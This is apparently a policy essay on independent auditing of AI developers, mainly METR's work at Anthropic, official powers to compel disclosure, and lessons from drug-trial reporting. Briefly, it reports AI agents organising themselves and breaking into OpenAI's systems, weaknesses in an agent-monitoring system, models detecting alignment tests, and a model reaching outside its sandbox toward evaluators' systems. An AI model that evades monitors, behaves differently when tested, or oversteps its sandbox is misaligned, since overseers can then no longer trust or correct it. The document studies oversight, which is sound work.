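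OpenAI set the dates and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own computers. Readers can therefore learn in great detail how the agents organised themselves, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner. In October, METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, after three weeks of attacks on it. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

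In a footnote to the August report, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator who needs the company's goodwill to be invited again is in a weaker position than one with a legal right to enter.

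### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic to study whether AI is speeding up AI research, a question outsiders could hardly have studied alone. If it is, each generation of models may arrive sooner than the last, and governments will have less time to respond. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

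The main public evidence is a score that combines results from many benchmarks. In METR's principal analysis, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Based on everything they had seen, most of the team estimated about 2, but said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

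METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but other factors, perhaps including hiring, probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the 80% is a subjective judgement and that Anthropic's own researchers disagreed about the share.

Access to unreleased models mattered here because their scores make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old pace, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Scores from public models alone left room for that argument. METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic staff, which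 is when the model could start to help with research on its successor.

The public could read the conclusion but not most of the reasons for it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, which went beyond the narrow categories it had announced in October. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in training methods, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. The details of bottlenecks are perhaps the biggest loss. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. This finding may matter more to a government than the current speed, but outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

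METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A trusted summary might have been enough if all of the evidence had supported one conclusion, but when experts can interpret the same figures differently, other experts need to see them.

Anthropic said it had redacted information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety framework, gave the same reason and also said the details were commercially sensitive, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The concern about speeding up other developers carries some weight for anyone who wants the whole industry to slow down. But it would also justify withholding almost any good evidence about the pace of research, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material would have helped a competitor.

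Midway through the study, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check on how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR could report the cancellation, so the public at least knows that the check was not completed.

### What the August risk report left out

During its stay, METR read two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less definite in the private version. It gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two "seems plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", as Brinsa reports.

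The public sentence was not false. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains that Anthropic was comparing its pace with the pace it would have had without AI assistance, whereas METR's headline figure compares the present with the past. The two can differ: if progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help, so AI would be multiplying its speed by about 1.7, which is still below two. This rough calculation ignores the help that researchers already had from AI before October 2025.

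But readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was or how unsure the company felt. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was commenting separately, thought they had crossed it. Five days after the review, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold.

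McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was "hard to say exactly" how much AI was speeding up research. That describes the evidence fairly, and it fits the private version of the August report better than the public one.

Publishing a carefully worded sentence about a private estimate is much less serious than hiding a failed test. But it is a documented case of a developer's public account sounding more reassuring than its internal one, and it came to light only because an outsider had read both.

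### Why full access may not settle the question

An evaluator can see everything a developer has and still not know the answer, because the developer may not know it either.

Tests become less useful once models score near the maximum, because further improvement barely shows. Anthropic's best tests of automated research had saturated in this way by August 2026, and the benchmarks behind METR's estimate have the same problem to a lesser degree. New tests take time to write, and they will saturate sooner if a developer improves its models twice as fast.

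Results also need interpretation. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated a twofold speedup for the company as a whole. Both could be right, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run, and many quick experiments lead nowhere. METR had made a similar point in May, when it concluded that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). That report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR cited the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions.

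A more awkward problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A hypothetical model might misbehave in 5% of real situations but never when it suspected a test. If it suspected 96% of tests, evaluators would see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of them. Running more tests would reduce random error but would not correct this underestimate.

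A model that mentions it might be in a test may still behave as it otherwise would, and some models misbehave anyway. Evaluators can also see this suspicion only when a model writes it down. More realistic tests help, as do records of how models behave in ordinary use, but outsiders can get those records only from the developer.

Some models try to cheat. When a configuration error made one of AISI's hacking tests impossible, the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, setting off a security alert. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimum figures because its detection software may miss some cases. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on interviews with 25 experts about how oversight might deteriorate. It covers audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents.

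### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators and compared them to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR itself admits that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to step aside.

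The comparison with banking is weak because a bank examiner works for a government that can punish the bank. The criticism of METR's independence is harder to assess. METR takes no fees from the companies it assesses. According to its list of updates, in August 2026 it reported funding commitments of about $71 million over six months. It has twice published criticism of Anthropic's risk reports. During the Anthropic study, one team member received a job offer from the company and declined it, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. These precautions are sensible, but it would be better if evaluators and developers did not recruit from the same small group of people.

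Accenture, a consulting firm, will embed evaluators to attack Anthropic's newest models and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess. It agrees that pooled or government money would be better, but is paying directly because neither exists yet.

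Accenture has many other clients, so losing one would matter less to it than to a small evaluator. But a client that chooses its auditor can replace it the next year, so an auditor that wants to keep the work has a reason to be lenient. The new Illinois law bars auditors from holding a financial interest in the developer, but the developer still hires the auditor. No standard yet defines what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

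The usual proposal is for a government to accredit auditors and set the standards they must meet. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, go further, proposing that the government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator, and the regulators could design their own methods and compete for customers. The government would check the regulators' results and withdraw the licence of any that fell short. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed a voluntary version in which developers certified by an approved private body would gain a defence against some lawsuits.

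Competition among licensed regulators is supposed to produce better tests than a ministry could write, but it could also reward the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark would deter this with the threat of losing the licence. That works for harms frequent enough to count, such as fraud or faulty medical advice. It is much less convincing for a rare catastrophe, because a careless regulator and a careful one would both have a clean record for years. To tell them apart, the government would have to examine their methods, which requires the expertise that the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

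A government could address the conflict of interest more simply by charging all developers a levy and paying auditors from the fund, choosing each developer's auditor, or fixing the length of each appointment so that a developer can't dismiss an auditor over an unwelcome finding. Developers might object that an assigned auditor could be incompetent or careless with secrets. The worry about secrets is real, since METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though the key only gave access to public models. Accreditation could include security requirements, but strict ones would leave fewer auditors to choose from.

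An auditor may also face a developer that is trying to mislead it. In its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand this. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The lowest is a time-limited audit, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the developer lies. Few people would expect the highest level to be workable if auditors had access only at the developer's invitation.

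### Researchers without an invitation

Most researchers get no special access from AI companies and test models through ordinary accounts. The tests that matter most, such as attempts to get past safeguards, often break the terms of service. A company can close the researcher's account or threaten to sue under anti-hacking laws. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued that the risk of such penalties discourages useful work, and more than 350 people signed an accompanying open letter.

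"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming", a 2024 paper, asks developers to make two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, with universities or other independent bodies vetting applicants so that companies cannot choose only researchers they favour. The second promise may be more important. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt AI safety research from a ban on circumventing digital locks, partly because it thought the main obstacle was companies' control over accounts rather than copyright law.

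Developers can object that a criminal caught extracting instructions for a weapon would claim to be doing research. Vetting researchers in advance would prevent much of this, and the protection for researchers would not cover anyone who used or spread the instructions. For the most dangerous subjects, a developer might reasonably insist on supervised access.

A safe harbour is easy to provide and would bring in people no company would have thought to invite, including those who study less-used languages or harms outside the usual list. They would still have only the access that customers have. Customers had no access to OpenAI's agents or to the models that Anthropic's staff use to build successor models, so outsiders need either the developer's consent or a law compelling access to test those systems.

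## Official demands for information and the protection of secrets

METR published its study of research at Anthropic with most of the best evidence redacted. Three weeks later, on 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to the company and gave it a week to supply the missing material. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), Byrne wanted either the full report or the omitted material in another form, along with the basis for each redaction.

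In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December to provide the redacted information. White wrote that it was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers, but did not explain each redaction separately. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

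Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title. He recognised the case for keeping sensitive material out of print, but pointed out that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a committee. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne's distinction is a good one, because both of White's reasons concern what rivals would learn, and rivals learn nothing from a document that MPs read and keep private. But Anthropic would have to trust the MPs to keep it private. METR saw the material under an agreement that set out what it could publish, whereas a committee can publish any evidence it holds. *The DCMS Committee, Facebook and parliamentary powers and privilege* (Kennon, 2018) explains that British courts will not intervene, because they do not question proceedings in Parliament.

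In 2018, another committee obtained internal Facebook papers from the founder of Six4Three, an app company that was suing Facebook in California, while he was in London. An American court had sealed the papers, but the committee published hundreds of pages of them that December (WILMap, 2018). Kennon, once the senior official in charge of Commons committees, said the episode "does not feel like a good precedent".

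### What a Commons committee can do about a refusal

A House of Commons committee has the power to "send for persons, papers and records". Hannah White of the Institute for Government describes how it escalates from an informal request to a formal summons, and then to a report to the House alleging contempt. After that it has few options. The Commons last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned someone in 1880, and Kennon says that only new legislation could revive either penalty. In his memorandum, Paul Evans, former Clerk of the Journals in the House of Commons, recalls that officials discouraged committees from using their formal powers in case a refusal exposed how weak those powers were.

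Dominic Cummings, who had run the campaign to leave the European Union, refused to give evidence, and the House of Commons formally admonished him in 2019. Less than four months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser, as Jones and Ludlam recount in *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal*.

Foreign companies are even harder to reach, because a committee cannot serve an order outside the UK. In 2011 the American head of Kraft Foods declined to appear and apparently avoided visiting Britain. Byrne's committee could summon Anthropic's British staff, but it might still not obtain a document held in San Francisco.

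In 2022 the Commons Committee of Privileges proposed making it a crime to ignore a committee's summons, but neither government since has taken this up. Australia, Ireland and New Zealand have penalties in law. Evans found no case in which anyone had used them, though he adds that a last resort may work because nobody has to use it. British ministers can also set up a public inquiry, which can compel documents on pain of a fine or prison.

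For now the committee must rely mostly on publicity and Anthropic's wish for good relations with Britain, which may be enough. Rupert Murdoch answered a summons in 2011, and Kennon assumes he did so because of his British businesses.

### What regulators can compel

The EU's AI Office is much better equipped. Its powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. *EU AI Regulation Enters the "Substantive Enforcement" Stage* (Gao, 2026, in Chinese) lists these powers by article of the AI Act: the office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model (92), order corrective measures (93) and impose fines (101). It can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the documents are not enough. For an evaluation, it may appoint outside experts and ask for access to the source code.

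A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus has since delayed other parts of the act. Rules for high-risk AI systems now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the package was still a proposal, found that the delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

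The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most capable models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what they had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A Commission spokesman had said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). So far it has mostly asked questions, and it may lack the staff to make much use of the answers. Lawfare cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030.

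The AI Office could probably demand the report that Byrne wants. Article 91 covers any information needed to assess whether a developer is complying, and the Code of Practice, which Anthropic signed, requires developers to assess the risk of losing control of their models. But the office must protect trade secrets, so it could not simply forward the report to London.

| Who asks | What they can demand | If the company refuses |
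|---|---|---|
| House of Commons committee | Papers within the UK | A reprimand from the House |
| EU AI Office | Documents, information and access to a model | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US Commerce Department, under Executive Order 14110 (until January 2025) | Regular reports on training, security and safety tests | A fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison |
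| US congressional committee | Testimony and documents that serve a legislative purpose | Prosecution, with up to a year in prison |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Reports on business practices, with no suspicion of an offence | A court order and daily fines |
| US state attorney general | Documents relevant to a possible breach of state law | A court order |

The United States briefly had its own reporting duty. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the weights and how their models did in adversarial safety tests. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence.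 Critics thought this stretched the act, since most AI development has little to do with military supply.

In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly and estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to file. It never finished the rule, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A reporting duty set by statute would have been harder to remove. The act generally keeps such reports confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the government learned from them.

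Congress can still demand documents and punish a refusal. Two former Trump advisers, Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, each served four months in prison in 2024 for defying congressional subpoenas. But the majority party usually decides whom to subpoena. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, partly over concerns about AI and data centres, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. They will therefore soon make those decisions.

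The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions for a general study, a less dramatic power that may suit evidence-gathering better. In January 2024 it ordered five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to describe the partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers, and a year later it published a staff report on its findings. State attorneys general mostly investigate suspected violations. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in gives the state another way to obtain information, because each side in a civil case can usually demand relevant documents from the other.

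### Which secrets to keep from whom

Developers give several reasons for secrecy, but most apply to publishing information rather than to sharing it with a regulator.

A trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect and that is valuable because competitors don't have it. Publishing the information permanently destroys the secret, but showing it to an official who must keep it confidential does not, and American federal employees who leak trade secrets can go to prison. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court treated a pesticide maker's test data as property. If the government had promised to keep the data secret and then disclosed them, it could owe compensation. Without such a promise, a company that submitted data in return for permission to sell had no claim. Legislators can therefore demand a lot of information, provided they set the terms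 in advance.

The worry about helping rivals often concerns the same information, but here the harm is to the public, because helping rivals speeds up the race. This too is mainly an argument against publication. But governments are not always neutral. A ministry that wants its own country's AI companies to catch up could use a list of Anthropic's research bottlenecks. That is a reason to restrict which officials read the list, and perhaps for a developer to be warier of foreign governments than of independent evaluators.

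Every extra copy of a secret is another that thieves could steal. In January 2024, hackers broke into a US government system that held security plans the law had required chemical plants to submit. The agency running the system found no evidence that the hackers had taken any plans, but the plants had no say in how well it protected the plans. Officials who need to examine model weights or a developer's defences should therefore do so on the developer's premises instead of taking a copy.

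The risk of misuse is a reason not to publish the details of tests of a model's weapons knowledge. It can also be a reason to show them to officials, because a developer may not know which details are dangerous until officials tell it. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for knowledge of nuclear weapons, where much of the expertise is classified.

Users' privacy is the best reason to withhold something from a government as well as from the public. People tell chatbots about their health, their politics and sometimes their crimes, and they may especially not want the state to read this. Regulators can usually manage with statistics. When someone needs the conversations themselves, a court can limit the harm to users' privacy. In the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a federal court ordered the company to give the other side 20 million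 ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, despite OpenAI's privacy objections. Removing those details protects users less when they describe their own lives, because the descriptions can still identify them.

Concerns about trade secrets and helping rivals apply to nearly all the evidence missing from METR's report, so Anthropic has a fair case against publishing that evidence but a much weaker one against letting anyone read it in confidence.

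### Publication, confidential disclosure and the options between

A company may be more candid about its doubts if only officials will read them. But the officials may be too close to the company to look hard for mistakes, and secrecy makes it hard to tell whether they acted on what they knew. Publication can even inform a government faster than a confidential report would. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

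Legislators who rely on secret evidence also have to defend costly rules to voters who cannot see it. If Byrne's committee read the full report, it could tell the public whether the missing evidence supports METR's conclusions, but it could not show why.

A redacted public version works better when someone outside the company checks the redactions. American courts often require a government agency that withholds documents to list each one with a reason, and a judge can read the disputed passages in private. Byrne's request for the basis of each redaction resembles that list. METR's new right to comment publicly on Anthropic's redactions provides a similar check without a judge.

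Secure reading rooms let people examine a document without taking it away. In 2016 German MPs could read drafts of a proposed trade agreement between the EU and the United States in a guarded room, without their phones. Greenpeace published 248 pages of the drafts a few months after the room opened. The leak may not have come from the room, but restricting one group of readers does little to protect a document if other copies are circulating.

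Another option is to give access only to professional advisers. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the Commission has drafted a procedure under which companies in AI Act cases would see its files only through outside advisers. Byrne's committee could similarly appoint two or three technical experts, bound by contract, to read the report and advise its members. The experts would also help members interpret the redacted evidence, much of which METR found ambiguous.

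Companies can report a combined total without revealing their own figures to anyone. Suppose three developers spend 40, 25 and 60 on safety testing. Each splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. The first might split 40 into 75, −50 and 15. Each developer then adds up the three numbers it holds and publishes only that sum. The published sums add up to 125, the true total, yet no developer has seen another's figure. Employers in Boston have used a version of this method to measure the pay gap between men and women without revealing their payrolls. The small number of frontier developers weakens the protection, because any two of the three in this example could subtract their own figures from the total and learn the third. The method also does not stop a developer from entering a false number.

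### Verifying a claim without revealing its basis

Cryptography offers some protection against false claims. The simplest tool is a commitment, in which a developer publishes a short digital fingerprint of a file, such as a set of test results. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the file's contents, but any change to the file would change the fingerprint. If a court or regulator later obtains the file, it can check whether anyone has altered it since the fingerprint was published.

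A zero-knowledge proof goes further by showing that a calculation came out as claimed without revealing what went into it. A developer would first commit to its model's weights with a cryptographic fingerprint, then run a test and produce a proof that the model with that fingerprint gave those answers. The regulator could check the proof without seeing the weights. However, producing these proofs takes a lot of computing time. In 2024 researchers at the University of Waterloo needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, and a serious test involves thousands of runs.

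Secure hardware is a cheaper way to protect both sides' secrets during a test. A sealed section of a chip runs the model and the test together, so the evaluator never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions. OpenMined, a non-profit, has tried this on a small model with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. But both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break the security of such hardware.

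These methods could usefully confirm the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models. They could not show that the test was a good one, that the developer had not run it 30 times, or that the tested model was the one its staff use. They also could not check METR's estimate of AI's share in the acceleration, because that was a judgement, and someone has to read the evidence behind a judgement to assess it.

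### Compelled speech

American disclosure laws face a constitutional obstacle that European ones do not. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people and companies speak. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which allows a state to require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells. The requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and must not be unduly burdensome. Courts examine other compelled statements more strictly.

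Two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, show the limits of the exception. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked parts of a state law that made social media companies report how they define and police categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because it thought this forced the companies to take positions on controversial subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a requirement that online services assess the risk of exposing children to harmful material and give the assessments to the state on request. Those assessments were confidential, but the court still applied the First Amendment. A legislature therefore cannot avoid First Amendment review just by having companies report to officials instead of the public.

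AI developers have begun to use these arguments. In December 2025 xAI challenged the California law that requires developers to post a summary of their training data, claiming that the law compelled speech and took trade secrets without compensation. A federal district judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its own too abstractly to show this. He also thought the law required facts about the data, not xAI's opinions. The ruling was preliminary, so it does not settle whether the law is constitutional.

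On this reasoning, the basic facts that SB 53 requires in every model report look safe from legal challenge. Its required summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are more open to challenge, because a developer could argue that the risk of catastrophe is as contested as the meaning of hate speech. California could reply that the summaries concern the physical dangers of the developer's own product, and that the developer chooses how to assess them. I find no clear answer in either Ninth Circuit decision, because both concerned policing other people's speech.

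The federal government has sided with the developers in general terms. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that might unconstitutionally compel disclosure and the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

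## What required testing and disclosure did in other industries

The case for defending AI laws like SB 53 in court depends partly on whether they work, and they are too new for anyone to know. But governments have required testing or disclosure for medicines, chemicals, pollution and surgery for decades, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

### Who has to prove that a drug works

Under the first US federal drug law, passed in 1906, a company could sell a medicine without giving the government any information about it. To stop the sale, officials had to prove that the label was false and, from 1912, that the seller intended to defraud. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes a case against a former shirt salesman who sold an extract of horsetail weed for diabetes. The government lost, even though it showed the jury death certificates of diabetics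 who had taken the extract.

Congress shifted the burden of proof for new drugs onto manufacturers in two steps, each after a disaster. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed 107 people, it required manufacturers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but approval was automatic if the agency did not respond in time. In 1962, after doctors had linked the sleeping pill thalidomide to thousands of malformed babies in Western Europe, Congress also required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a new drug worked, and replaced automatic approval with a ban on selling the drug until the FDA approved it.

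FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* explains that the agency also had to re-examine drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. It asked manufacturers for evidence on about 3,400 products. By 1984 it had found about 2,225 of them effective for at least one use, according to FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*. About a third still lacked adequate proof after more than twenty years. Some of those drugs may have worked, but their makers had been able to sell them without finding out whether they did.

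The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after the 1962 requirement to prove effectiveness, and that patients had lost more from this than they gained from avoiding useless drugs. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an advocacy text that argues the FDA does more harm than good, still relies on his study. But new drugs were also becoming rarer in Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1978 that over the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. The law therefore probably explains some of the decline but not all of it.

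### The trials that doctors never saw

The 1962 law required companies to give the FDA the results of all the trials behind an application, but they could still choose which ones to publish in journals, so doctors did not necessarily see all the evidence. Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's records with the published literature for 74 trials of 12 drugs in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008).

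| What happened in the journals | Trials the FDA judged positive | Trials the FDA judged negative or questionable |
|---|---|---|
| Published, in line with the FDA's view | 37 | 3 |
| Published as if positive | – | 11 |
| Not published | 1 | 22 |
| Total | 38 | 36 |

A 2008 study found that 48 of 51 published antidepressant trials (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials it reviewed (51%) to be positive. The drugs also looked 32% more effective on average in the journals than in the full data. The study could not determine how often companies had withheld results and how often journals had rejected them. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* describes how a company can make a failed trial look successful by omitting an unfavourable outcome or presenting a secondary outcome as the main one. *Reporting bias in medical research*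 found examples of such bias in 40 medical conditions.

This is some of the best evidence of selective disclosure in any industry, and it exists only because the FDA had a nearly complete record to compare with the journals.

From 2005 the leading medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers had not entered in a public registry beforehand, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials. A follow-up study by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Companies had accurately published 47% of the negative trials, up from 11% in the earlier study. The published results exaggerated the drugs' effect half as much as before, and not at all when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. All eight missing or misreported trials concerned two of the four drugs, so some companies had changed much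 more than others. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part, but they accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought much of the improvement anyway.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Registration also makes researchers say in advance which outcome they will use to judge whether a treatment worked. If a drug has no effect on any of 20 unrelated outcomes, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant by luck. A researcher who chooses the main outcome after seeing the results can report that one.

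Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Trial investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials showed a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so without registration, investigators might have claimed success in nearly half of them.

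Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that this does not prove registration caused the fall. Registration went from none of the trials to all of them at a single date, so its effect can't be separated in the data from that of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add anything. The institute had also become directly involved in running most of the trials. In addition, the paper lists 18 of the 25 later trials as first funded before the registry opened in 2000. Registration may have limited how researchers reported those trials, but it can hardly have influenced their original design.

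Low success rates are also normal for very large trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 such trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Compared with that rate, the earlier heart trials were unusually successful, as one would expect if some researchers had chosen their outcomes late, but 8% is also low.

### A duty that many ignored

The 2007 law also requires sponsors of many trials to post their results in the registry, normally within a year of completion. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked all 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 41% of these trials on time and for 64% in total. The US government's trials had the lowest on-time rate, at 31%.

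The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day, but uncollected fines had passed $5 billion by the time of Turner and colleagues' follow-up. An internal FDA analysis (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law. In March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. By late April it had issued eight formal notices of noncompliance in five years (Wicks and Clissold, 2026, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*). Two biotechnology companies received noncompliance letters in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

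The FDA's commissioner accuses companies of suppressing bad results. Wicks and Clissold, who write for a law firm's blog, mostly blame missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible. DeVito and colleagues' findings give the lawyers' explanation some support, because companies reported more reliably than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, which usually have less money at stake in hiding a failure. But doctors still lack the results they need, even if the cause is disorganisation.

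Even a poorly enforced duty seems to help. California universities posted results for 46% of their trials, compared with 77% of trials under federal mandates, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. The comparison is rough because the two groups of trials also differ in other ways. Outsiders can use the registry to see which results are missing, since each trial has a public entry and a completion date. They can also catch inconsistencies. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found at least one discrepancy between the registry and the journal article in 74% of the late-stage trials it checked.

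Governments have less leverage once a product is on sale. The FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021 on condition that its maker carry out a further safety study. Hilzenrath (2026) reports in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that the study had enrolled only 21 of a planned 300 patients by the autumn of 2025. Meanwhile, the agency had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused. Tavneos may be an extreme case, since RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* cites research in which companies completed the required follow-up for nearly nine in ten drugs. But that completion rate is not very reassuring if the unfinished studies are of the drugs officials had the most doubts about.

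### Chemicals and "no data, no market"

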